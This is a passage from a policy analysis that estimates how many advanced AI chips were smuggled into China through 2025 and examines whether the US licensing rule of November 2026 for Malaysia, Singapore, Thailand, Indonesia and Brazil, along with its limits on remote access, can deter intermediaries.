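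The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips a year per dealer, which gives roughly 117,000 chips for 2024. With 38 dealers selling 204 chips each, the total would be under 8,000, and with 150 dealers selling 12,000 each it would be 1.8 million. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, so it raises the total by around a fifth to include chips that buyers import without a dealer.

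An online advertisement is weak evidence of a sale. CNAS warns that some dealers may have no real stock and others may run several shops, so estimates based on advertisements could be too high. They could also be too low, because the largest dealers may not advertise at all, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

The resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI blended this with the diversion result, giving diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. Blending raises the median somewhat, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and narrows the interval. The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. However, the estimates partly rely on the same news stories, and five of the 12 diversion cases also appear on the resale list, so the blended interval of 290,000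 to 1.6 million is probably too narrow.

### Three estimates that share their inputs

Two other estimates are often quoted beside Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but the article discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026.

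Epoch AI converted all three to common units. Its version of the CNAS model gives a slightly lower median than the one CNAS published:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 chips; 103,000 H100-equivalents | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 chips; 312,000 H100-equivalents | 452,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 chips; 159,000 H100-equivalents | 280,000 chips; 480,000 H100-equivalents | 663,000 H100-equivalents |

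The three estimates share data and methods, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, modelled on the CNAS one. Epoch AI took its dealer numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. If CNAS is wrong about how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk does, and each Blackwell counts for more than an older chip. ChinaTalk also treated every chip in the CNAS figure as a full H100, although CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s.

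Past forecasts are another reason for caution. In October 2023 the CNAS researchers gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times as high. They also gave only about a 20% chance that working cloud companies, rather than small shell companies, were a major channel in 2024. But Supermicro's customer and Megaspeed, the two companies that now dominate Epoch AI's list of cases, both presented themselves as businesses with data centres to fill.

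Customs statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch AI's April report, but this method does not need a detection rate or a count of dealers. Under-reporting in Malaysia makes sense, because smugglers risk more by declaring exports honestly there than by declaring imports honestly in China.

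At the prices and chip mix that Epoch AI assumes for the Supermicro servers, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. This route alone would then account for a substantial part of Epoch AI's total. The gap is indirect evidence, because two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, for example if they record a shipment under different categories or credit it to different countries.

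### Figures that may reach into 2026

The estimates above stop at the end of 2025. On 12 November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) gave a much higher figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the production and destination of AI chips. The figure leaves out models Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) repeated the figure on 4 December in *No Red Flags* and called the smuggling undeniable.

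A gigawatt measures electrical power, so the number of chips depends on how much each one draws. Tom's Hardware calculated that 1.5 gigawatts would power 2.1 million H200s, at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s, at 1,000 watts each. Both results assume that SemiAnalysis counted only the chips' own power. A data centre also powers ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS report, estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case would need over 100 megawatts. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in those servers, and at that ratio 1.5 gigawatts would run at most about 1.2 million.

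Even 1.2 million chips would be about two and a half times Epoch AI's central count. If the mix of models were the same as in the Supermicro case, they would equal about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's range. Some of the difference could be chips that arrived in 2026. Otherwise, investigators have probably detected less than a tenth of the smuggling, or SemiAnalysis is counting something that Epoch AI leaves out. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis says the US Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion about the scale. But SemiAnalysis has not said how many chips it counted or which generations they were, so its figure is harder to check than Epoch AI's.

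### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia used to dispute that much smuggling took place. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. When reports later claimed that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and then moved to China. The spokesperson said such smuggling "seems far-fetched", but that Nvidia follows up every tip.

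That denial covered only one elaborate method, not simpler ones such as the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case. There is also evidence against Huang's argument that the largest systems were too bulky to smuggle. Besides the rack found in Shanghai, there is a second large Gigabyte system, a GB200, which Chinese bank papers list as security for a loan, according to il Giornale's *Nvidia, trovati in Cina i chip esportati illegalmente*.

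Nvidia has a better argument about Megaspeed. Grunewald reports that after visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, and Huang said the company had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, Megaspeed should come off Epoch AI's list, and the hand calculation at a 25% detection rate drops from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100-equivalents. If instead all of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, the result rises to about 790,000.

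Sceptics can also point out that the courts have established little about how many chips were smuggled. In the Houston-area case, Epoch AI cites the plea deal for its figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Most of the other quantities come from untested allegations or from journalists' interviews with dealers, who may exaggerate. Counting smuggled chips may also overstate how useful they are. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can fix the problems.

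These are good reasons to doubt any particular total, but the guilty pleas and the serial numbers in the Shanghai loan papers disprove the old position that there was no evidence of diversion. The public evidence is still compatible with totals from the low hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to well over a million.

### Smuggled chips and licensed chips

Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that BIS approved the sale of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing data, which the government normally keeps confidential. The chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. An H200 performs as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the chips approved in those six months have more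 total computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for two years of smuggling.

Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* reports that the data mark a number of large approved orders as "not shipped" and that Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China, half the number of chips that Epoch AI attributes to the Supermicro case alone.

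Lawful supply was larger in earlier years. ChinaTalk estimates that China lawfully bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips through 2025, almost the same as its estimate for smuggling. Nearly half of the lawful total came from about 1.5 million H20s. H100-equivalents understate the H20's usefulness, because it has high memory bandwidth and may be better than an H100 at running finished models, though it is much worse at training new ones.

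How much smuggling matters depends on how much computing power China gets from other sources. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chipmakers supply 904,000 H100-equivalents and that Chinese companies rent about a million more abroad. By these figures, smuggled chips make up a quarter of the computing power inside China, but only about 16% of all the computing power Chinese companies can use.

If the approved H200s arrived in large numbers, Chinese buyers would have less reason to pay smugglers for H100s and H200s. They would still want Blackwells, which these licences do not cover. Smuggling could therefore fall after November 2026 because the United States sold China more chips, even if the new licence requirement stopped no smugglers.

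### How large a fall would show up, and when

A rule could cut smuggling in half without these methods showing it. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's central estimate is 480,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 189,000 to 1.29 million, a factor of nearly seven. If researchers made a separate, equally uncertain estimate for 2027, its central figure would have to be about three-quarters lower, at around 120,000, before they could be 95% confident that smuggling had fallen at all.

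Repeating the same method each year would help measure changes in smuggling, because some of the errors would cancel out. If investigators always found the same share of smuggled chips, a one-third fall in the number they found would mean smuggling had fallen by a third. But a licence requirement is likely to change that share. Suppose investigators find 50,000 smuggled chips a year both before and after the requirement takes effect. If the share they find has risen from a quarter to a half, smuggling has fallen from 200,000 chips a year to 100,000. If it has dropped to an eighth because smugglers have switched routes, smuggling has doubled to 400,000.

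Evidence also arrives late. Prosecutors charged the Supermicro defendants about ten months after the shipments at the centre of the case, and the Earthmade arrest came at least 21 months after the shipments it concerned. Late evidence mostly raises estimates. The Supermicro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. The first estimates for 2027 will therefore probably be too low, which could make the new rule look more effective than it is. A reasonably complete list of 2027 cases is unlikely before 2029.

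Customs data are available sooner. If the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records closed during 2027, that would suggest fewer chips were being smuggled through Malaysia, though smugglers might have switched to routes through another country.

Prices inside China could be the earliest sign of whether the rule is working. CNAS found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost not much more than chips bought lawfully in the United States, and that dealers could deliver within weeks. Epoch AI allows for resale prices 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, so the baseline is uncertain. If the rule makes chips much harder to get, dealers should soon charge more and take longer to deliver, unless licensed H200s arrive in the meantime.

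## Why would a country-wide rule hinder intermediaries?

An intermediary in Kuala Lumpur buys servers from a manufacturer, which US law generally allowed, and then sells them to China, which US law forbids. A country-wide rule also requires a licence for the purchase. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk he thinks this helps because companies in the biggest smuggling hubs now have to get a licence from the US government before they can buy the chips.

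The full argument makes several further claims, each partly right but with its own weak point. If every sale to Malaysia needs a licence, a seller can no longer ship just because the order looks normal, and a front company gains nothing from being new and unknown. BIS learns who is buying the servers and which building they are for before they leave, and a local owner cannot quietly sell them on. A network that gets round all of this will still have spent more time and money.

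### Making the unlicensed sale the offence

Suppose a manufacturer ships 100 servers to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, and the company sends them to Shenzhen. Before 19 November 2026, to punish the manufacturer, US authorities had to show that the servers were meant for China or a Chinese company, and that the manufacturer knew this or had reason to know it. Most of the evidence would be in the buyer's messages, a Malaysian warehouse or a Chinese data centre. Under the new rule, they need to show that the chips were powerful enough to be covered, that they went to Malaysia, and that the sale had neither a licence nor an exemption. They should be able to establish most of this from the shipping papers and BIS's files, wherever the servers ended up.

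In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, make a similar point about chipmaking machines. They argue that if rules were based on what a machine can do rather than what the buyer says it is for, regulators would not have to prove that anyone knew of or intended its misuse.

The change matters less in a criminal trial. Only wilful violations of US export control law are crimes, so prosecutors would still have to show that the seller knew the sale was unlawful. That should be easier than proving the seller knew about a secret plan to ship to Shenzhen, especially if the seller has a compliance department. BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction without proving knowledge.

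Most of this pressure falls on the manufacturer. Foreign violators could face Entity List designations or temporary export bans, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A server maker has factories and customers it cannot abandon, unlike a shell company, which its owners can drop the day BIS lists it. Until November, a manufacturer that knew little about its buyer was fairly safe as long as it saw no red flags. Now it has to make sure there is a licence or an exemption, however little it knows.

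The smuggler can respond by having someone apply for a licence with false information. If BIS grants it, the manufacturer can lawfully ship, and prosecutors must again prove deception. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a facility in Singapore that gets chips under a valid licence and then reroutes them to China. The paper still favours licensing, but calls for more officers to inspect sites in person. The false application does give prosecutors a new charge, because lying to the US government to get a licence is a crime even if the servers never reach China, whereas a forged lease shown to a private seller was mainly evidence of some other offence.

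A requirement that depends on the destination is easier to check, but it won't deter anyone unless officials enforce it. The headquarters rule has required licences since November 2023, yet FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) concludes that American firms may have sold an untold number of chips in breach of it for over a year. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now tells companies to report themselves if they have violated the headquarters rule by reading it too narrowly.

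### Front companies and lists of names

According to Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, smugglers can set up a shell company online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's B300, one of its most powerful chips, costs at least $500,000 in the United States, so the company might cost 1% as much as the first server it buys. To put that company on the Entity List, BIS has to discover it, gather evidence and publish a notice. By then, the owners may be using another one.

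A country-wide rule covers a new company from its first day, even if nobody at BIS has heard of it. Being new also becomes a disadvantage, because an official reading the application can ask what the company did before it wanted 100 servers. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes BIS guidance that customers should show a business record from before October 2022, when the chip controls began. A dormant shelf company could pass a check of the registration date alone, but an old company with real customers and a working data centre is much harder to buy than a newly registered one.

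Exemptions from a country-wide rule can let smugglers use front companies again. An exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each company in many countries receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence, and it set no limit for the country as a whole. Ten shell companies could have imported 17,000 chips a year, and setting them up might have cost less than one server. Burga proposed cutting the allowance to 200 chips in suspected smuggling hubs unless the chips had added security features. BIS has since abolished the exception.

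The November rule instead exempts buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. A network could try to qualify by giving its Malaysian front company an American parent. These sales must be reported to BIS, but according to National Law Review the report isn't due until the first business day of the following month, when the servers could already be in China. An American parent does carry a risk for smugglers, because it needs people and bank accounts within reach of US courts. That risk did not deter the Houston-area smugglers, who used a US shell company.

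### The same argument about chipmaking machines

The argument against lists of names appeared earlier in the debate over chipmaking equipment. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe two chip plants in China run by SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. An automated overhead track carries silicon wafers between them, so they work as one factory. The United States had listed only one of the buildings, and the other could import equipment said to be for older types of chip. Patel and his co-authors conclude that regulators should treat all Chinese chip plants as interchangeable and assume they cannot control how anyone uses a machine once it is in the country.

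AEI draws the same conclusion about lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. It says US rules rely heavily on the Entity List, which leaves unlisted companies free to buy. Fedasiuk and Torres want Congress to require a country-wide presumption of denial for advanced machines going to China and other high-risk places. In testimony, McGuire (2025) also called for wider country-wide restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) seeks them from allied governments.

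This supports the point about front companies, but it only partly applies to Malaysia. If BIS presumes it will refuse everyone, it rarely has to tell an honest buyer from a front. In the five transit countries it will decide case by case, because many of the buyers are genuine, so officials will still have to do the sorting that sellers did badly, though with more information. There are also far fewer lithography machines than AI chips to track. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, shipped 374 of the older deep ultraviolet machines worldwide in 2024, few enough for a regulator to follow one by one. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled AI chips that year is 169,000.

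The country-wide equipment controls closed the gap between listed and unlisted buyers, but demand moved to products below the threshold. In 2024, Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading allied suppliers, according to CNAS (2025), 66% more than in 2022, when the United States introduced country-wide controls on advanced tools. AEI credits the controls with keeping the most advanced lithography machines out of China, but says that chipmakers there have used older ones to increase production much faster than US officials expected. Demand for AI chips could shift in a similar way. Chinese companies were already modifying gaming cards to run AI in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

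### What BIS can see in an application

In the licensing system that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the seller's application names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. BIS learns little from one application that the seller doesn't already know, but it can compare applications from every seller. Suppose a front company has a building with 5 megawatts of power and orders 4 megawatts' worth of servers from each of four manufacturers. Each manufacturer sees an order that fits the building. BIS would see 16 megawatts of servers going into a 5-megawatt building and could ask why before any shipped.

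BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen for unauthorised remote users. It also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. BIS could similarly require a Malaysian buyer to report regularly where its servers are, and refuse to license its next order if the reports stopped.

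But a company that forges a lease to show a manufacturer can send the same lease to BIS. Officials who cannot visit the site may approve an application they cannot verify. Even a visit may not help, since prosecutors allege that the Supermicro network put false labels on dummy servers for a US inspection. BIS says it will also weigh factors other than the buyer, namely US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement. A front company in a cooperative country could benefit from that country's good record.

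Officials may also know who a buyer is and still approve the sale. Two of the Chinese companies that the Commerce Department cleared to buy Nvidia chips early in 2026 had links to the army, according to The Insider's *WP*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. The licence requirement gave the government a chance to refuse these sales, though approving them may have been deliberate policy.

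An insider in the manufacturer's sales team can tell the front company what BIS will ask and vouch for it as a long-standing customer, but cannot grant the licence. Two of the Supermicro defendants allegedly worked to get the company's own holds on shipments lifted, whereas the hold that BIS requested in August 2025 was still in force the following March. A decision made outside the company is most useful when someone inside it is working for the smugglers. The insider could still arrange for the servers to ship without a licence, perhaps under a false description, but would then leave evidence of an offence in the company's records.

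### Resale inside the transit country

Requiring a licence only for the first sale would achieve little if the buyer could then resell to anyone in the same city. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) named resale by non-Chinese third parties as one of the gaps in US controls. An honest data-centre operator in Johor, in southern Malaysia, could buy servers, use them for a year and sell them to a broker in Kuala Lumpur. Under those controls, neither sale would need a licence if the broker had no Chinese parent and the operator suspected nothing.

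A&O Shearman explains that the new requirement covers chips transferred "to or within" the five countries. The operator in Johor therefore now needs a licence to sell to the broker, even if the servers travel only a few hours by road. This prevents a smuggling network from having an honest company apply to BIS for a licence and then buying the servers from it.

Many such servers may be for sale. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) quotes Sean Johnstone of Goldman Sachs, who noted an unusually large number of used AI systems on the market after the rule came out. He linked this to data-centre operators in Southeast Asia reducing their exposure. Without the rule on in-country transfers, a broker with cash could have bought these systems without dealing with Nvidia or a server maker.

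These sales are also the hardest to police. The servers don't cross a border, so neither side files a customs declaration, and a local owner may not know that American law applies to second-hand equipment. BIS might learn of the sale only when a serial number turns up in China. Operators that want more Nvidia chips have a good reason to follow the rule, because BIS can cut off their supply. But the operators with servers to sell are the ones leaving the business, so they have much less to lose.

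### A simple model of the smuggler's profit

The last part of the argument is about money. A smuggler's expected profit on one server can be written as:

expected profit = M − C − (p × L)

M is the resale margin, or the price in China minus what the smuggler paid. C is the cost of the front company, paperwork, brokers and freight. The chance of getting caught is p, and L is the loss if that happens, including seized goods, fines and lost business.

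The example below uses Epoch AI's range for resale prices, 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The other figures are invented for illustration. The server costs $500,000 and getting caught costs $1 million. The licence requirement raises the smuggler's other costs from $50,000 to $100,000 and the chance of getting caught from 10% to 25%.

| | Resale at 1.5 times | Resale at 2 times |
|---|---|---|
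| Price in China | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Resale margin (M) | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected profit without the rule | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| Expected profit with the rule | −$100,000 | $150,000 |

At the lower price, the rule ends the trade because the smuggler would expect to lose money on every server. At the higher price, it cuts the profit by more than half, but the trade continues. The smuggler's break-even price rises from $650,000 to $850,000. If Chinese buyers will pay more than that, the rule makes smuggled servers more expensive but doesn't stop the smuggling.

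Delay alone adds little to a smuggler's costs. If the smuggler borrowed the full $500,000 at 15% a year and waited six months for a licence, the interest would be $37,500. Refusals can cost far more. Suppose a convincing front company with some real data-centre space costs $2 million to set up and applies for 100 servers. If BIS approves one such company in four, the network spends $8 million on front companies for each successful order, or $80,000 per server. If BIS approves one in 40, the cost is $800,000 per server, which is more than the margin in either column of the table. The rule's effect on intermediaries therefore depends greatly on how often officials can recognise a front company.

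Some people also have more to lose than others if they are caught. A shell company's foreign owner who never visits the United States may lose little more than the money tied up in the last shipment, while an executive at an American manufacturer can face years in prison. The rule is therefore more likely to deter the people who supply the network than those who run it.

### When a higher price ends the trade

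Prices in China rose far above Epoch AI's range during 2026. An eight-chip B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million yuan ($1 million) by April, against a US list price of around $550,000, according to The Next Web (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million by November, compared with $500,000 to $600,000 in the US. That is a five- or sixfold mark-up. Freedom Bunker, citing the South China Morning Post, gives a higher US price and a mark-up of 2.5 to 4 times.

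Margins like these can absorb almost any extra cost. With the rule in place, the smuggler in the example would expect to make $400,000 per server by reselling at 2.5 times the purchase price, and $1.65 million at five times. If the chance of getting caught were 25%, the smuggler would have to lose $7.6 million per server when caught to wipe out the expected profit at five times the purchase price.

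Earlier enforcement helped create these margins. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from the spring, quotes industry sources who say a crackdown on smuggling had dried up supply while demand from Chinese technology companies was strong. Anyone who could still get servers earned more on each one. If half as many servers arrive and each sells for three times as much, the smugglers' total revenue goes up by half. The crackdown has still achieved what matters to Washington, which is that fewer chips reach China, but the remaining smugglers have more money for false papers and bribes.

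There is a limit to what buyers will pay. A Shenzhen trader named Wu told The Washington Post that prices rise when the US government or Nvidia restricts supply, but that beyond a certain point demand becomes very low, which is bad for business. The Insider reports that Wu put the price of a B300 server at $2 million two months earlier. CryptoRank's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch* reports that Nvidia says it provides no service for diverted systems, so buyers also have to allow for repairs.

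How much buyers will pay for a smuggled server depends on their alternatives. Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would rent eight B300s around the clock for about six years at US rates. Few companies would buy a smuggled server at that price if they could rent the same chips abroad. But the November rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies. If that restriction works, some of them will buy smuggled servers instead and bid up the price, and the licence requirement will be less likely to make smuggling unprofitable.

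At late-2026 prices, the rule is unlikely to end the trade by raising costs, so it would have to stop smugglers from getting servers at all. If manufacturers refuse to ship without a licence and BIS turns the front companies down, intermediaries will have no servers to sell, even at a sixfold mark-up. This works only while they cannot buy the same servers in a country without the requirement, and McGuire expects them to try. Burga reaches a similar view through a different argument, that blanket bans have to cover every country suspected of helping smugglers, at a growing cost to American chip companies.

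## What does the US rule of November 2026 require, and what has followed?

The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, contains two separate controls that press reports often conflate. One is aimed at smuggling and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The other limits how much computing power a data centre in any foreign country may supply remotely to Chinese companies. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips manufactured abroad, but that has little bearing on smuggling.

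BIS (2026) dated its press release announcing the rule 15 November, but most reports use 16 November, the day BIS filed the text for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it at once, while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

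A scandal at Nvidia helps explain when the rule came out, though officials must have started on it well before then. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after press reports of an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and the rule came out three days later. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that he was back in the job before the end of the month. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk notes that the 132-page rule could not have been written in a few days, and he believes the text had stalled at the Commerce Department.

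### The licence requirement for five countries

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this requirement depends only on an item's destination, not its use. It covers items under 3A090 and 4A090, the related ".z" entries, and associated software and technology.

The stated reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). McGuire told ChinaTalk that all four Southeast Asian countries are among the world's top eight importers of AI chips relative to GDP, with Singapore third. High imports are only a hint of smuggling, because these countries also have many data centres that keep their chips. Brazil fits the stated reason less well. McGuire presumes that BIS added it because large data centres are being built there for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese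 owner, and others, which seems more like a concern about remote access than about diversion.

BIS decides applications for the five countries case by case and considers how well each country's own export controls work, so a government's weak controls can hurt an honest buyer's chances. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, says that Singapore and Malaysia have export control laws, whereas Thailand has not fully implemented its system and Indonesia has no dedicated one. An application from Jakarta may therefore be less likely to succeed than an identical one from Singapore.

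The five countries join about 40 that already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Many of those now get easier treatment than the newcomers, so on paper a buyer in Saudi Arabia starts in a better position than one in Singapore. Within the earlier group, BIS presumes it will refuse licences for the most powerful chips to countries under a US arms embargo and approve them for the others, A&O Shearman explains.

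Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence, provided the supplier reports each month's shipments to BIS. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its control number and TPP, the quantity, and the date. They need not include serial numbers, which Gigabyte needed to trace the rack found in Shanghai, so BIS would have to ask the manufacturer for them.

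This exemption may cover much of what the region imports. Malaysia's largest cloud operators are mostly Western, according to its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. If American companies buy most of the chips, BIS will have fewer applications to examine and can spend longer on each. The burden falls on local organisations that want to own their chips. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA that these include telecoms companies, research institutes, government-backed AI projects, and traders who buy servers in Singapore and ship them on.

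The rule allowed almost no transition period. Goods already in transit when it was published can still arrive under the old terms if the supplier completes the shipment by 19 December, 30 days after publication. Everything else has needed a licence or an exemption since 19 November.

The Secretary of Commerce can also extend the requirement to more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The US could use this power if smugglers move elsewhere, as McGuire expects. According to Asianet Newsable, Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures against them, including import restrictions.

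### How a Malaysian cloud company buys servers now

A Malaysian-owned cloud company in Johor might order 100 eight-chip B300 servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan. Before 19 November, the manufacturer would check the company's name against the Entity List, find out who owned it, and perhaps get a promise not to resell. If nothing looked wrong, it could ship the servers without applying to BIS for a license, and BIS might never hear of the order.

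Now the manufacturer needs a licence before the servers leave Taiwan. The application identifies the buyer, and BIS can ask where the servers will go and what the company did before it tried to buy them. The manufacturer must also ask who the cloud company's customers are, because renting to Chinese firms could trigger the second control. Even if BIS approves the sale, the cloud company needs another licence before it sells any of the servers to a different firm in Malaysia.

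A few changes to the facts would make the purchase much easier. If the cloud company had an American parent, the manufacturer could ship at once and report the sale the following month. If the servers had been at sea on 19 November, they could have entered without a licence. If the company only needed computing power, it could rent it from an American cloud provider without owning any chips.

Even a legitimate buyer now has to wait. Hendrichs expects delays of months for new projects and says that lenders will withhold loans until borrowers can say when the chips will arrive. A front company faces the same wait and is less likely to be approved.

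### The worldwide limit on renting chips to Chinese companies

The second control applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same limit covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

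Dividing the limit by the TPP of one H100, 15,832, converts it into chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. The Vanguard USA repeats TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. The limit allows fewer of the newer chips. McGuire puts it at roughly 200 of the most advanced Blackwells, which implies about 60,000 TPP each. By that figure, a data centre could rent out two of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks without exceeding the limit, but not three.

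WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. McGuire says the allowance is still a meaningful number of chips, but that the most advanced models need thousands or perhaps hundreds of thousands.

The limit applies to the combined use of all Chinese customers at a data centre, and an operator cannot avoid it by spreading them over several connected sites. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two sites. Each site's total is 7.9 million TPP, well under the limit. If a network lets the sites share work as one pool, they are "linked data centers" and their combined 15.8 million TPP exceeds the limit.

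A Chinese company still appears free to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. That might be enough to run finished models for its users. Training a large model is harder to split up this way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

Renting through a middleman does not avoid the limit either. Holland & Knight explains that if a Singapore company trains a model for a Chinese one, the computing power it uses for that purpose counts towards the limit. Carrying the data in by hand, as the four Chinese nationals with hard drives did in Kuala Lumpur, would probably not avoid it, because the test is whether a Chinese company gets access to the computing power. If the servers their employer rented held 2,400 H100s, their total was about 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit.

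One kind of use is exempt. A data centre may go over the limit if the computing power serves only systems that recommend products, services or content, such as those that rank social media posts. The supplier must report this use to BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

### What suppliers must ask, and what happens after delivery

Under BIS's general guidance, a supplier can rely on a customer's word unless something looks suspicious. For chips going to foreign data centres, however, the supplier now has to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing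 Power* (2026) treats such a refusal as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve.

These questions could also hinder smugglers. A front company that claims to run a data centre must now explain who uses it, and a supplier can phone a supposed customer more easily than it can inspect a building abroad. The duty also applies outside the five countries, so it may help if smuggling moves elsewhere. But a network that forges leases can also forge a customer list and have friends pose as customers when the supplier calls.

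The control still applies after delivery. When a supplier ships chips without needing a licence, it must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one. BIS treats a switch from permitted renting to renting above the limit as an in-country transfer, even though the chips do not move. The data centre's operator is responsible for getting permission, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

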